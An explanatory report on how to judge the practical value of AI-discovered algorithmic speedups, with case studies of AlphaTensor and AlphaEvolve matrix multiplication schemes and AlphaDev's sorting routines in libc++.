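# Assessing the Practical Significance of AI-Discovered Algorithmic Improvements

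## What a reported speedup says and what it leaves out

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Most problems can be solved by several algorithms, some of which need less time or computing power than others. Since the early 2020s, companies and universities have reported that AI systems found more efficient ones, including ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps, shorter sorting routines, faster code for graphics chips (GPUs) and better methods of training language models. These reports usually lead with a single headline figure, often a maximum or a best case. That figure can be correct without showing whether anyone saves time or money.

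An improvement counts here as AI-discovered if it came from reinforcement learning (a program learns by trial and error which moves earn a reward), evolutionary search (a program keeps a pool of candidates, alters them and retains the best) or a language model that proposes code. Autotuning, the conventional automated search over a program's settings or variants, does not count, though it is often the fairest comparison. The boundary is not sharp. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) place their system, AlphaEvolve, in a line of work on automatic code improvement that goes back to the 1980s and used enumeration, genetic search and random sampling long before language models could write programs.

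These methods share a loop of proposal, evaluation and selection. In AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the blocks that the system may change, and writes an evaluator, a program that checks and scores each candidate. The system gives a language model an earlier program from a database, along with other past attempts and their scores. The model returns an edit, the evaluator runs the edited program, and the result goes into the database, where high-scoring programs become the starting points for later edits. Novikov and colleagues call this code evolution, and when they switched off the reuse of earlier programs and gave the model the same starting program every time, the results got worse. The loop improves whatever the evaluator measures, which may be running time on a real chip, a count of arithmetic steps or the output of a simulator.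 The engineer's choice of what to measure and what to leave fixed also sets the search space, the set of solutions the search can reach.

### Two readings of a percentage

Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. A job that took 60 seconds has a speedup of 2x if it now takes 30, and 1.33x if it now takes 45. Percentages can be ambiguous. "23% faster" can mean that the new code does 1.23 times as much work per second, which cuts the running time by 18.7%. It can also mean that the running time fell by 23%, which is a speedup of 1.30x. The "average 23% kernel speedup" in the AlphaEvolve paper can be read either way (a kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix product, on a GPU or similar chip).

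| Advertised as | Time saved, if speed rose by that much | Speedup, if time fell by that much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% faster | 4.8% | 1.05x |
| 23% faster | 18.7% | 1.30x |
| 50% faster | 33.3% | 2x |
| 90% faster | 47.4% | 10x |

For small gains the choice hardly matters. At 90% it is the difference between nearly halving the time and cutting it to a tenth.

In *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, a running list of faults he finds when reviewing computer-systems papers, Heiser says the original system must be in the denominator. Going from 60 seconds to 45 is then a 25% improvement, and he calls it dishonest to say that the original was 33% slower. That seems harsh, since the same ratio is fine when written as 1.33x, but one of his examples shows how misleading the wrong denominator can be. In a published paper, the time for one system call rose from 0.39 to 2.28 microseconds, almost sixfold, but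 the authors divided the difference by the new time and reported an "82.89% slowdown". They later corrected it. Reporting both running times in seconds avoids the problem.

### One number for many tasks

Most reports cover more than one program, so someone has to choose how to summarize the results. In an invented example, an AI system rewrites five programs and achieves speedups of 1.0x, 1.1x, 1.2x, 1.5x and 100x. The last column shows what would change if the best speedup were 1000x.

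| Summary | How to compute it | Result | With 1000x as the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | the largest value | 100x | 1000x |
| Arithmetic mean | the sum, divided by five | 21.0x | 201x |
| Geometric mean | the fifth root of the product | 2.9x | 4.6x |
| Harmonic mean | five, divided by the sum of the reciprocals | 1.46x | 1.47x |
| Median | the middle value | 1.2x | 1.2x |

Every figure in the table is correct. Someone could truthfully announce a speedup of "up to 100x" or "21x on average", although four of the five programs gained 1.5x or less and the fifth accounts for 20 of the 21 in that average.

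A second defect of the arithmetic mean of ratios is that it can make each of two programs look slower than the other. In an example from *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), program A takes half as long as program B on one task and twice as long on another. The ratios of A's time to B's are 1/2 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so A appears to take 25% longer. The ratios of B's time to A's have the same mean, so B also appears to take 25% longer. The geometric mean is 1 both ways, which is the main reason Heiser and many others prefer it.

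But a geometric mean does not measure how much time is saved, because it ignores how long each program runs. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) gives the example of a program that runs for three days and another that runs for three seconds, where a small gain on the first is worth far more than a large gain on the second. In the five-program case, if each program originally took 100 seconds, the total falls from 500 seconds to 342, a speedup of 1.46x, which equals the harmonic mean. If the program with the 100x speedup had instead taken one second originally, the total would fall from 401 seconds to 341, a speedup of 1.18x.

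Specialists still disagree about which mean to use. The 2009 paper rejects all three, while Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, argues that the choice depends on what the user cares about. He recommends the geometric mean if a given relative gain matters equally on every program, whatever its length, and the harmonic mean, with each program weighted by its share of the original time, if total time matters. He also reports that most 2023 papers at MICRO, a leading computer architecture conference, did not state which average they used. Practical savings depend on total time, so the weighted harmonic mean is the relevant one for judging them. The geometric mean is better read as a sign of how broad the gains are.

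The choice of score can change which model ranks first. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 16 AI coding agents speed up 32 scientific programs and reports both scores. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest geometric mean, 3.94x against 3.83x for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Sonnet leads on the average share of running time saved, with 67.4% against 59.4%. The rankings differ because going from 1x to 10x and going from 10x to 100x raise a geometric mean equally, though the first saves 90% of the original time and the second only another 9%. Three Opus runs that the provider's safety system stopped do not explain the reversal, since both scores count them as no gain. Both scores also treat a program that became slower as unchanged. Heiser, by contrast, wants evidence that performance did not drop elsewhere as well as evidence that it rose where the authors were trying to improve it.

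### What stands on the other side of the ratio

The baseline is the existing method or code that the new one is compared against. Speedup is a ratio, so a slow baseline raises it just as fast new code does. Sometimes the baseline is out of date. In Heiser's example, one paper improves on the standard method by 20%, and a later paper reports a 22% improvement on the same standard, although its gain over the best method available by then is about 2%. In other cases the baseline is current but badly set up. Heiser suspects this happened to his own system, whose default configuration had debugging switched on.

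Settings alone can produce a large speedup. Liu and colleagues took one version of GROMACS, a program for simulating molecules, and varied only how they built and launched it. Its speed ranged from 0.29x to 2.12x the task's baseline. Comparing the best configuration with the worst would show a sevenfold speedup with no new algorithm. This is why people ask for a tuned baseline, one whose settings somebody has optimized as carefully as those of the new method. Tuning the baseline does not always change the result much. When Liu and colleagues rescored their agents against a baseline with better settings, each agent lost only 0.5 to 2.4 points.

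These problems also occur in research that doesn't involve AI. *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018), a survey of 50 papers on systems security, counts 12 without a proper baseline and 5 that did not make clear what the baseline was. In *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations*, Bailey (2009) revisited twelve ways of distorting performance figures that he had first listed as a joke, and added real examples from peer-reviewed papers. Automated search increases the risk of misleading results because it tries thousands of candidates against the same evaluator and keeps whichever scores best, even if it scored well by accident or through a flaw in the test.

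### Counting steps and timing them

Two common measures of an algorithm's work are its operation count, the number of arithmetic steps or instructions it uses, and its wall-clock time, the elapsed time on real hardware. Anyone can verify an operation count on paper, and it holds on every machine. But it leaves out the time a processor spends moving data to and from memory, and it counts slow and fast steps equally. An algorithm that saves a few multiplications but requires many more additions and copies may well run slower.

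Wall-clock time has its own weaknesses, including noise. Liu and colleagues timed the unmodified version of each of their 32 programs against its own baseline, which should give a speedup of 1x, and got values between 0.923x and 1.017x. A 3% speedup from a single run would be hard to distinguish from noise. On GPUs, errors in the timing code can also produce false speedups.

The inputs tested matter as much. Heiser describes a graph in which a database's throughput grew almost in step with the number of clients. The graph stopped at 32 clients, and performance collapsed beyond that. The machine had 32 processor cores, and a real database serves several clients per core. A measurement can also leave out some of the resources a program uses. A program that moves part of its work to an idle core finishes sooner, but the owner of the machine still pays for that core.

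The faster code must also give the right answer. A search's evaluator usually tests correctness on some inputs, and code that skips a required step can pass if the tests don't cover that step. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a second verifier hidden from the agents, with inputs the agents have not seen. To check this verifier, they built eight deliberately invalid programs. It rejected all eight, including four that had passed tests of the single component each program changed.

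### From the part to the whole

A microbenchmark times one component in isolation. Heiser accepts conclusions from microbenchmarks only in the rare cases where everyone agrees that the component is the bottleneck. Users notice the end-to-end saving, which is the reduction in the time or cost of the whole job. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967, relates a component's speedup to the end-to-end saving.

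Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let p be the share that goes to the component. The rest takes 1-p. If the component becomes s times as fast, its time shrinks from p to p/s and the rest stays as it was, so the new total is (1-p) + p/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speedup of the whole job:

S = 1/((1-p) + p/s)

If a hypothetical component that accounts for 5% of a job's running time becomes twice as fast, the new total is 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975 of the old time. The overall speedup S is about 1.026, and the job takes 2.5% less time. Even if the component became infinitely fast, the job would take only 5% less time. A 1.1x speedup of a component that accounts for 60% of the time would save more, 5.5%. The component's share of the running time usually affects the total saving more than its speedup does, and it is the number that announcements most often omit. A reader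 who knows the component's speedup s and the fraction of total time saved can calculate the share p, since the fraction saved equals p(1-1/s).

Nematallah shows that the law is a special case of the weighted harmonic mean, with one part at speedup s and the other at 1x. That is why the 100x program did so little for the total in the five-program case. The law assumes that the parts run one after another and do not affect each other. On modern hardware some parts overlap, and speeding up a part that is not the bottleneck saves no time. Each part's share of the runtime also changes as other parts get faster. In a quantum circuit simulator, Liu and colleagues found a code change that gave a 1.01x speedup by itself and 6.4x once another change was in place. Measuring a component once can therefore understate its value as well as overstate it.

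### The questions for each case

The same questions apply to a sorting routine and to a method of training language models:

- Compared with what? The answer should name the baseline, its version and its settings, and say whether something better already existed.
- Measured how? Operations, simulated time and wall-clock time are different claims, and an average needs its name.
- On what hardware and inputs? A gain on one chip and one problem size may vanish on the next, and inputs that the search itself used are weak evidence about others.
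- What share of the total? Amdahl's law applies twice, to the component within the job and to the job within all the computing its owner pays for. The search has a cost too: Novikov and colleagues put what AlphaEvolve can afford to spend on evaluating a single candidate at around 100 compute-hours.
- Found by whom? People choose the problem, write the starting program and build the evaluator. The useful comparison is with what an engineer or an autotuner would have found from the same start with the same effort.
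- Checked by whom? A measurement by the developers is evidence, but outsiders who can run the code on their own machines may find errors that its authors had no reason to look for.
- Still in use? Savings accrue only while people run the code. Upstreaming, the acceptance of a change into the main version of a shared software project, is a good sign because maintainers with no stake in the announcement have to agree to it, but later versions can still replace the code.

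## Matrix multiplication: fewer multiplications and running time

Multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, makes up most of the arithmetic in training and running neural networks and a large part of it in scientific simulation, so even a small saving in time would be valuable. AI systems have produced two record-low counts of the multiplications needed. Both counts are correct, but neither came from an experiment that measured running time.

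### Strassen's seven products

The schoolbook method combines each row of the first matrix, A, with each column of the second, B. For 2x2 matrices, the top-left entry of the result C is a11·b11 + a12·b21, and the other three entries have the same form. That makes 8 multiplications and 4 additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7 multiplications, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out like this:

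| Product | Formula |
|---|---|
| p1 | a11 · (b12 − b22) |
| p2 | (a11 + a12) · b22 |
| p3 | (a21 + a22) · b11 |
| p4 | (a12 − a22) · (b21 + b22) |
| p5 | (a11 + a22) · (b11 + b22) |
| p6 | a22 · (b21 − b11) |
| p7 | (a21 − a11) · (b11 + b12) |

The entries of C are then c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6, c12 = p1 + p2, c21 = p3 + p6 and c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3. For c12, p1 equals a11·b12 − a11·b22 and p2 equals a11·b22 + a12·b22. The a11·b22 terms cancel, leaving the correct value, a11·b12 + a12·b22. This method requires 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4.

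This is hardly worth doing for 2x2 matrices of numbers, but the a's and b's can themselves be matrices. The formulas don't require a·b = b·a, which is generally false for matrices, so one can cut each large matrix into four blocks and apply the formulas to the blocks. Each of the 7 block products is then a smaller matrix multiplication, to which the method applies again. Doubling the side of the matrices therefore takes 7 times as many multiplications instead of 8. Multiplying two matrices of side n = 2^k takes 7^k multiplications, or n^(log2 7) ≈ n^2.807, compared with n^3 for the schoolbook method.

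Applied twice, Strassen's method multiplies a 4x4 grid of blocks with 7 × 7 = 49 products. A scheme that uses 48 products lowers the exponent in the running time to log₄ 48, about 2.792. Each level of recursion saves one block multiplication in 49, or about 2%, and two levels save 4%. Saving more than 10% takes six levels, with each side of the matrix cut into 4,096 pieces. Practical programs usually stop after one or two levels because ordinary multiplication is faster on small blocks.

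A low exponent is a poor guide to speed. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) gives the lowest known exponent as about 2.3713, but many of the improvements that led to it have such large constants that they matter only for astronomically large matrices. The paper also reports that even the more usable fast methods are often slower in practice than the classical one.

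### The records: 47 and 48

In 2022, Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaTensor in *Nature*. This reinforcement-learning system treats the search for a multiplication scheme as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that encodes the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts one product from the array, and the game ends when only zeros are left. The system loses a point for every move, so it learns to find schemes that use few products.

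For 4x4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 products, two fewer than Strassen's, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. The only numbers in that arithmetic are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so unwanted terms cancel if each occurs an even number of times. With ordinary numbers they would remain, and the answer would be wrong. The scheme could be useful in coding theory or cryptography, where matrices of zeros and ones are common, but it doesn't help with simulations or neural networks.

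AlphaEvolve, the code-evolution system from the previous section, produced a 48-product scheme in 2025 that does not have this restriction. It uses complex numbers, which include i, the square root of −1. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that searches for schemes by gradient descent (many small corrections that each reduce an error). AlphaEvolve rewrote that program in 15 steps, with changes that included the error function and how the search adds random noise, and the rewritten program found the scheme. The evaluator ran each version of the program from several random starting points and scored it on the fewest products it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers, so that only exactly correct schemes counted. Running time was not part of the score, and the paper reports the matrix schemes by their number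 of products.

The same setup lowered the known number of multiplications for 14 matrix shapes, but only matched the existing counts of 23 for 3x3 matrices and 93 for 5x5. The exponent of a rectangular scheme is three times the logarithm of its number of multiplications, divided by the logarithm of the product of the three dimensions. By this measure, only three of the 14 schemes improve on Strassen's 2.807: the 4x4 scheme, a 54-multiplication scheme for 3x4 by 4x6 matrices (2.798), and a 63-multiplication scheme for 3x4 by 4x7 (2.805). The other eleven are records for their shapes, but repeated use of Strassen's method still has a lower exponent.

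### The objection about complex numbers

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that the 48-product scheme would help the many applications that use only real numbers. The scheme multiplies complex numbers even if both matrices are real, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones. If just one of the 48 products were complex, the scheme would need 47 + 3 = 50 real multiplications, and if all of them were, it would need 144. Both counts are worse than 49. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who stresses that he is no expert on this problem, thought the scheme might help with long series of high-precision products of dense complex matrices, which he took to be a rare case.

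He was right to be wary of the scheme as published, but in the same month, June 2025, Dumas and colleagues released a version with 48 real multiplications. Their method inserts an invertible matrix V and its inverse between A and B, which leaves the result unchanged because A·B = (A·V)·(V⁻¹·B). This change of coordinates turns a valid scheme into another valid scheme with the same number of products but different coefficients. They first demonstrate it on Strassen's method, where a badly chosen change introduces unnecessary imaginary numbers into the seven products. They then use the same technique to remove the imaginary numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme. Its symmetries can generate all 48 products from two of them, so the researchers only had to find coordinates in which those two products, and the four symmetries that generate the rest, contain nothing but ordinary fractions.

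The new version requires division by 2, so it fails in arithmetic modulo 2, the only setting where AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme works. Moran and colleagues later turned the search for suitable coordinates into a general procedure. Given a scheme with complex coefficients, it either finds an equivalent rational scheme or proves that none exists. The procedure reproduces the result of Dumas and colleagues. Moran and colleagues also prove that no change of coordinates can make all the coefficients in AlphaEvolve's schemes integers.

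In November 2024, half a year before the AlphaEvolve paper, Igor Kaporin published a 48-multiplication scheme for complex 4x4 matrices. He had found it with nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical method, which suggests that ordinary search could reach 48 as well. Dumas and colleagues cite his scheme as a "previous similar result", but Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to find such an algorithm. Judged only by the number of multiplications, that claim looks doubtful. However, Moran and colleagues prove that no real scheme is equivalent to Kaporin's, so it was AlphaEvolve's different scheme that led to a version for real matrices.

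### Why an older method with 46 does not compete

Abraham Waksman had already multiplied 4x4 matrices with 46 multiplications in 1970. He refined a trick by Shmuel Winograd, which starts from this identity:

a1·b1 + a2·b2 = (a1 + b2)·(a2 + b1) − a1·a2 − b1·b2

The left side is a piece of an ordinary row-by-column product. On the right, a1·a2 depends only on the row and b1·b2 only on the column, so each can be computed once and reused across that row or column. A 4x4 product has 16 entries with two such pieces each, and each piece takes one further multiplication, for 32 in all. The row products add 8 and the column products another 8, which brings the total to 48. Waksman reduced it to 46.

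But multiplying out the right side produces b2·a2 where the left side has a2·b2. These are equal for numbers but generally not for blocks, so the trick works only on single numbers and cannot lower the exponent. Novikov and colleagues mention in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but do not work recursively. The "56-year record" in press reports was for schemes that also work on blocks. Throughout those years, a method with fewer multiplications was available for 4x4 matrices of numbers.

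### Additions and memory traffic

The number of products in a scheme does not determine its number of additions. The 48-product scheme of Dumas and colleagues needs 315 additions and scalings (multiplications by simple constants such as 2 or 1/4), down from 1,216 in a naive version before software removed repeated work. A follow-up paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), gives formulas that correspond to 230 of these operations for the program that uses the fewest and 284 for a variant with smaller rounding errors. Strassen's method applied twice needs 18 additions of half-size blocks, each equivalent to four additions of quarter-size blocks, plus 18 quarter-size additions in each of the seven smaller products, for a total of 198. Winograd's variant needs 15 additions instead of 18 at each step, for a total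 of 165.

| Method for a 4x4 grid of blocks | Block products | Additions and scalings |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 48 |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | 198 |
| Winograd's variant, applied twice | 49 | 165 |
| 48 products, 2025 program | 48 | 315 |
| 48 products, cheapest program | 48 | 230 |
| 48 products, more accurate variant | 48 | 284 |

The 48-product program with the fewest additions uses one fewer product than Winograd's variant but 65 more additions. Multiplying two blocks of side m takes about 2m³ operations and adding them takes m², so in theory the program needs fewer operations in total once m exceeds 33, which means matrices larger than about 132x132. As the blocks grow, the saving approaches 2%.

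That holds for one level of recursion. If the recursion went down to single numbers, the additions at the small sizes would add up. The total would be about 8.19·n^2.792 operations for the 48-product program and 6·n^2.807 for Winograd's variant, and the first is smaller only if n is above roughly 1.2 billion. Dumas and colleagues can reduce the 8.19 to 7 by first rewriting the matrices in another basis, but the same technique reduces Strassen's constant to 5.

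On a real chip, additions take more time than their share of the operations suggests, because the chip has to fetch the numbers from memory. The Nvidia V100, a data-center GPU from 2017, is rated at up to about 15.7 trillion single-precision operations per second and can move about 900 billion bytes per second to and from memory. At these rates, multiplying two 2,048x2,048 blocks of an 8,192x8,192 matrix takes at least 1.1 milliseconds. Adding two blocks involves very little arithmetic, but the chip has to read both and write a third, which moves about 50 million bytes and takes 0.056 milliseconds. By this rough calculation, the 65 extra additions take 3.6 milliseconds, more than three times the time saved by doing one fewer block product.

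This is close to a worst case, because a well-written program does many of the additions while the blocks are already on the chip for other work, but someone has to write that program. Dumas and colleagues call removing complex numbers a first step towards practical use. The remaining tasks they list include finding an order of operations that needs little temporary memory and uses the cache well.

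Specialized hardware also makes it harder for methods with fewer multiplications to save time. The V100 has tensor cores, circuits built only for matrix products, and each one does all 64 multiplications of a schoolbook 4x4 product, with the additions, in a single clock cycle. A method with 48 multiplications would save no time inside such a circuit. It could still be used on large matrices split into blocks, with the tensor cores multiplying the blocks. But tensor cores raise the chip's maximum rate about eightfold in half precision without speeding up the memory, so the method's extra additions take up a larger share of the running time. Google's machine-learning chips, called TPUs, also do schoolbook multiplication in fixed hardware.

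### Rounding error

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. Strassen-type methods add and subtract entries that have nothing to do with each other in the final result and count on the surplus terms cancelling later. With rounded numbers the cancellation is slightly off. The usual way to compare methods is a guaranteed upper bound on the error, which grows as a power of the matrix size n. A smaller exponent is better. Dumas and colleagues computed the exponents in their 2026 paper:

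| Scheme | Inputs measured by largest entry | Inputs measured by root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen | 3.585 | 2.772 |
| Winograd's variant | 4.170 | 3 |
| 48 products, 2025 version | 4.085 | 2.628 |
| 48 products, 2026 variant | 3.605 | 2.335 |

The ranking depends on how one measures the size of the input matrices. Strassen's method still has the best bound when size is measured by the largest entry, as in most earlier analyses. The 2026 variant of the 48-product scheme has a better bound than any other fast method they know of when size is measured by the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In their tests on random matrices, the actual errors followed the second ranking, and the new variant was almost always the most accurate. Rounding error is therefore not a reason to prefer Strassen's method to the 48-product scheme. However, the variant needs 284 additions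 and scalings, while the program with the fewest needs 230. All of these fast methods also have weaker error guarantees than schoolbook multiplication, whose standard bound has exponents of 2 and 1.

### Measured running times

Strassen's method can save time on real machines, though making it do so took decades of work. In 2016 Jianyu Huang and colleagues published a version for ordinary processors that does the block additions while the standard routine is copying data anyway. It needed no extra working memory and saved time on much smaller matrices than people had assumed it could. Huang, Yu and van de Geijn published a GPU version in 2020. On a V100, one level of Strassen was up to 1.11x as fast as Nvidia's library routine, and two levels, with additional memory, up to 1.19x. If additions took no time, the limits would be 8/7 (1.14x) for one level and 64/49 (1.31x) for two.

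In code written by specialists, one level of Strassen's method began to save time at a matrix side of about 1,536, and two levels at 7,680. The first figure is nearly a hundred times the side of 16 at which one level begins to need fewer operations. Even with no extra overhead, the 48-product scheme would raise the 1.19x speedup only to about 1.21x, so going from 49 products to 48 gains little.

Fawzi and colleagues measured running time in a separate experiment from the one that produced the 47-multiplication algorithm. They rewarded AlphaTensor for finding algorithms that multiplied 8,192x8,192 matrices quickly on a particular chip, once on a V100 and once on a TPU v2. The resulting algorithms were faster than both the standard multiplication routine on each chip and Strassen's method applied twice. DeepMind reported a gain of 10 to 20% over the standard routines for large matrices. The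 algorithms beat Strassen's method even though they used the same number of multiplications and more additions. The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, could merge those additions into efficient steps.

The gain depended on the hardware. When the researchers ran each algorithm on the other chip, it performed worse than the one found for that chip. GPU kernels have the same problem, discussed in a later section. Human programmers have also achieved a gain in this range, as Huang and his co-authors got a 1.19x speedup from a 1969 method on the same type of GPU. The two teams used different software, so we cannot tell from their figures which code is faster.

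Researchers have found a somewhat larger saving for a narrower problem, multiplying a matrix by its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged). Statisticians do this whenever they compute correlations between many variables. The result is symmetric, so a good method needs to compute only about half of it. In 2025, Rybin and colleagues presented RXTX, an algorithm for this problem that they found by combining machine learning with conventional combinatorial optimization. It divides the matrix into a 4x4 grid of blocks and uses 26 general block products and 8 smaller matrix-times-transpose products.

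To compare RXTX with older methods, let M be the number of multiplications in a general product by Strassen's method, and R the number RXTX needs at the same size. RXTX uses 26 general products of quarter size, which take M/49 multiplications each, and 8 transpose products of quarter size, which take R/49 each. So R = 26M/49 + 8R/49, which gives R = 26M/41, or 0.634M. The earlier recursive method needs 2M/3, or 0.667M. RXTX therefore needs about 5% fewer multiplications, and this saving does not grow with each level of recursion, as the gain from 49 to 48 does. In the team's own test on a processor, with a 6,144x6,144 matrix, RXTX took about 9% less time than the standard library routine. That routine uses no Strassen-type savings, so part of the 9% comes from Strassen's method.

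None of these papers reports that a standard numerical library has adopted an AI-found scheme. Dumas and colleagues distribute theirs with PLinOpt, a research package for generating and shortening such programs. The 2025 paper comes with a script that anyone can use to confirm by algebra that the 48-product scheme is correct for matrices of every size. Neither the AlphaEvolve paper nor the two by Dumas and colleagues compares the wall-clock time of the 48-product scheme with that of a tuned library routine.

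## AlphaDev's sorting routines in the C++ standard library

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that assembled short sorting routines from single processor instructions. Since 2022, three of these routines have been part of libc++, a widely used version of the C++ standard library maintained by the open-source compiler project LLVM. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), reports speed improvements of up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. Both figures compare the new routines with the library's older code, which lacked a technique that programmers already knew.

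### Branches and sorting networks

To sort a long array, the library picks one element as a pivot, moves smaller elements to one side and larger ones to the other, and repeats this on each side until the pieces are short. Dedicated routines then sort the pieces of three, four or five elements. One large sort calls these routines thousands of times.

The obvious way to sort three numbers is with a series of "if" statements. Each one is a branch, a point where the next instruction depends on the result of a comparison. A modern processor starts on later instructions before it has that result, so it has to predict which instructions come next. A wrong prediction typically wastes ten to twenty clock cycles, and predictions are often wrong when the numbers are random.

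A conditional move makes the guess unnecessary. This instruction copies a value only if the last comparison had a certain outcome, and the processor continues with the same next instruction either way. Sorting two numbers takes four instructions: one saves a copy of the first number, one compares the two, and two conditional moves swap them if they are in the wrong order.

A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps, the same for every input. One network for three elements compares the second with the third, then the first with the third, then the first with the second. Given 9, 8, 7, these steps produce 9, 7, 8, then 8, 7, 9, then 7, 8, 9. Each step takes four instructions, and loading and storing the three numbers takes six more, for a total of 18. The best networks for four and five elements have five and nine steps, so the same calculation gives 28 and 46 instructions.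 AlphaDev had to beat these three human benchmarks.

### One instruction fewer

AlphaDev treats programming as a single-player game, as AlphaTensor did with matrix multiplication. Each move appends one instruction to the program, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and on its length or measured running time. Testing can prove these routines correct. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) explains that a routine without constants depends only on the relative order of its inputs, so a three-number routine that sorts all 6 possible orderings, or a five-number routine that sorts all 120, will sort any input of that size.

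| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human benchmark | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three elements | 17 | 18 | |
| Exactly four | 28 | 28 | |
| Exactly five | 42 | 46 | |
| Up to three | 21 | 33 | −3.9% |
| Up to four | 37 | 66 | −5.3% |
| Up to five | 63 | 115 | −5.8% |

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three elements saves one instruction through what Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. Call the numbers A, B and C. After the first step, B is no larger than C. The second step finds the smaller of A and C, which the next step compares with B. If that number is less than B, it can't be C, so it must be A. The program can therefore use the A it already has instead of saving another copy before the last exchange.

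The trick is clever, but the instruction it removes, a copy between registers, is one of the least demanding for a processor. Ullrich and Hack point out that modern processors perform it by relabelling registers, without using an arithmetic unit. The copy still takes up instruction cache space and some decoding capacity.

AlphaDev matched but did not beat the textbook network at four elements because no shorter program exists with the instructions it was allowed to use. The network has 20 instructions in Ullrich and Hack's count, which excludes loads and stores. They searched all programs of 19 instructions and found none that sorts four numbers.

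For the routines that accept a varying number of elements, AlphaDev's programs used 36 to 45% fewer instructions than the human benchmarks but took only 4 to 6% less time. The shortest and the fastest programs came from separate searches, so the two figures may not describe the same code. Each timing covers 10,000 random inputs, and the saving is one to two clock cycles per sort. AlphaDev's programs share work between lengths. Given four elements, its version sorts the first three and then runs a simplified routine to place the fourth, while the human benchmark has a separate network for each length. None of the variable-length routines went into libc++.

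Mankowitz and colleagues report a much larger gain, about 3x, on a routine that decodes integers in a Google data format. AlphaDev's solution also has no branches. Much of the gain may come from slow reference code, which the next section discusses.

### Where the 70% comes from

In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, Marco Gelmi of DeepMind (marcogelmi, 2022) proposed replacing libc++'s routines for sorting three, four and five elements. His benchmarks compare the library before and after the change, so the baseline for the 70% is the older code. That code, which a later LLVM patch shows in full, consisted of nested "if" statements. To sort five elements, it sorted the first four, then compared the fifth with its neighbours one at a time and moved it down until it was in place.

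Very little of the 70% speedup can come from AlphaDev's shorter programs. The library's five-element routine corresponds to a 43-instruction program, which the team preferred to the 42-instruction one because it translated into more efficient C++. The sorting network has 46 instructions, and removing three register copies does not make it 70% faster, but avoiding several branch mispredictions might.

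Louis Dionne, the LLVM reviewer who had the final say on the patch, said that the new code produces conditional moves instead of branches and that this is "basically where the improvements come from". Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the absence of branches and the swap move, but don't say how much each contributes.

A trial during the review supports Dionne's reading. A reviewer asked whether the routines would also help with a type that holds either an integer or nothing. marcogelmi tried it and found that speed was about the same on an Intel chip, but sorting four or five elements was 14% slower on ARM. He thought the compiler was not generating conditional moves for this type. So the same algorithm gained nothing when it was probably running without conditional moves. The test doesn't isolate their effect, because comparing two such values also takes more work than comparing two integers.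 LLVM did not extend the routines to this type.

The routine's advantage also depends on the order of the data. Another reviewer noticed poor results for four elements. Gelmi replied that the routine did very well on random data and badly only when the benchmark repeatedly sorted the same ordering. In that case the processor comes to predict every branch correctly, which removes the older code's main disadvantage. Gelmi considered such data unrealistic, but real data are often partly sorted, and the advantage is probably smaller there than on random numbers.

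The patch covers only integers and floating-point numbers stored next to each other in memory and sorted by plain "less than" or "greater than", so it doesn't speed up sorting a list of customers by name. A sorting network always makes the same number of comparisons, three for three elements, while branching code can sometimes stop after two. When comparisons are slow, as with long strings or a programmer's own ranking function, the extra ones could take more time than avoiding branches saves.

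Amdahl's law explains the drop from 70% to 1.7%. The three small routines took at least 2.4% (1.7/70) of the time of a large sort if both figures are reductions in time, or at least 4.1% if both are increases in speed. These are minimums because 70% is the best case for one length. Most of the remaining time goes to partitioning, which AlphaDev did not change. A program that spends a tenth of its time on such sorts would finish only about 0.17% sooner.

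Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers call these routines trillions of times a day, but each call is so short that the total saving is small. In the ARM trial, the older code took about 6.5 nanoseconds per element, or about 32 for five elements. Even if every call saved 30 nanoseconds, a trillion calls would save 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours of work for one processor core. On these generous assumptions, ten trillion calls a day would free three or four cores worldwide.

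### Would engineers or ordinary search have found it?

Programmers could already replace the branches without AI. Michael Codish and colleagues published branch-free sorting networks for small arrays in 2015, and Timo Bingmann, Jasper Marianczuk and Peter Sanders published a detailed study of them in 2021. Mankowitz and colleagues cite the 2021 study and treat sorting networks as the best human code. The four-element routine that went into libc++ is the five-step network and uses no AlphaDev trick.

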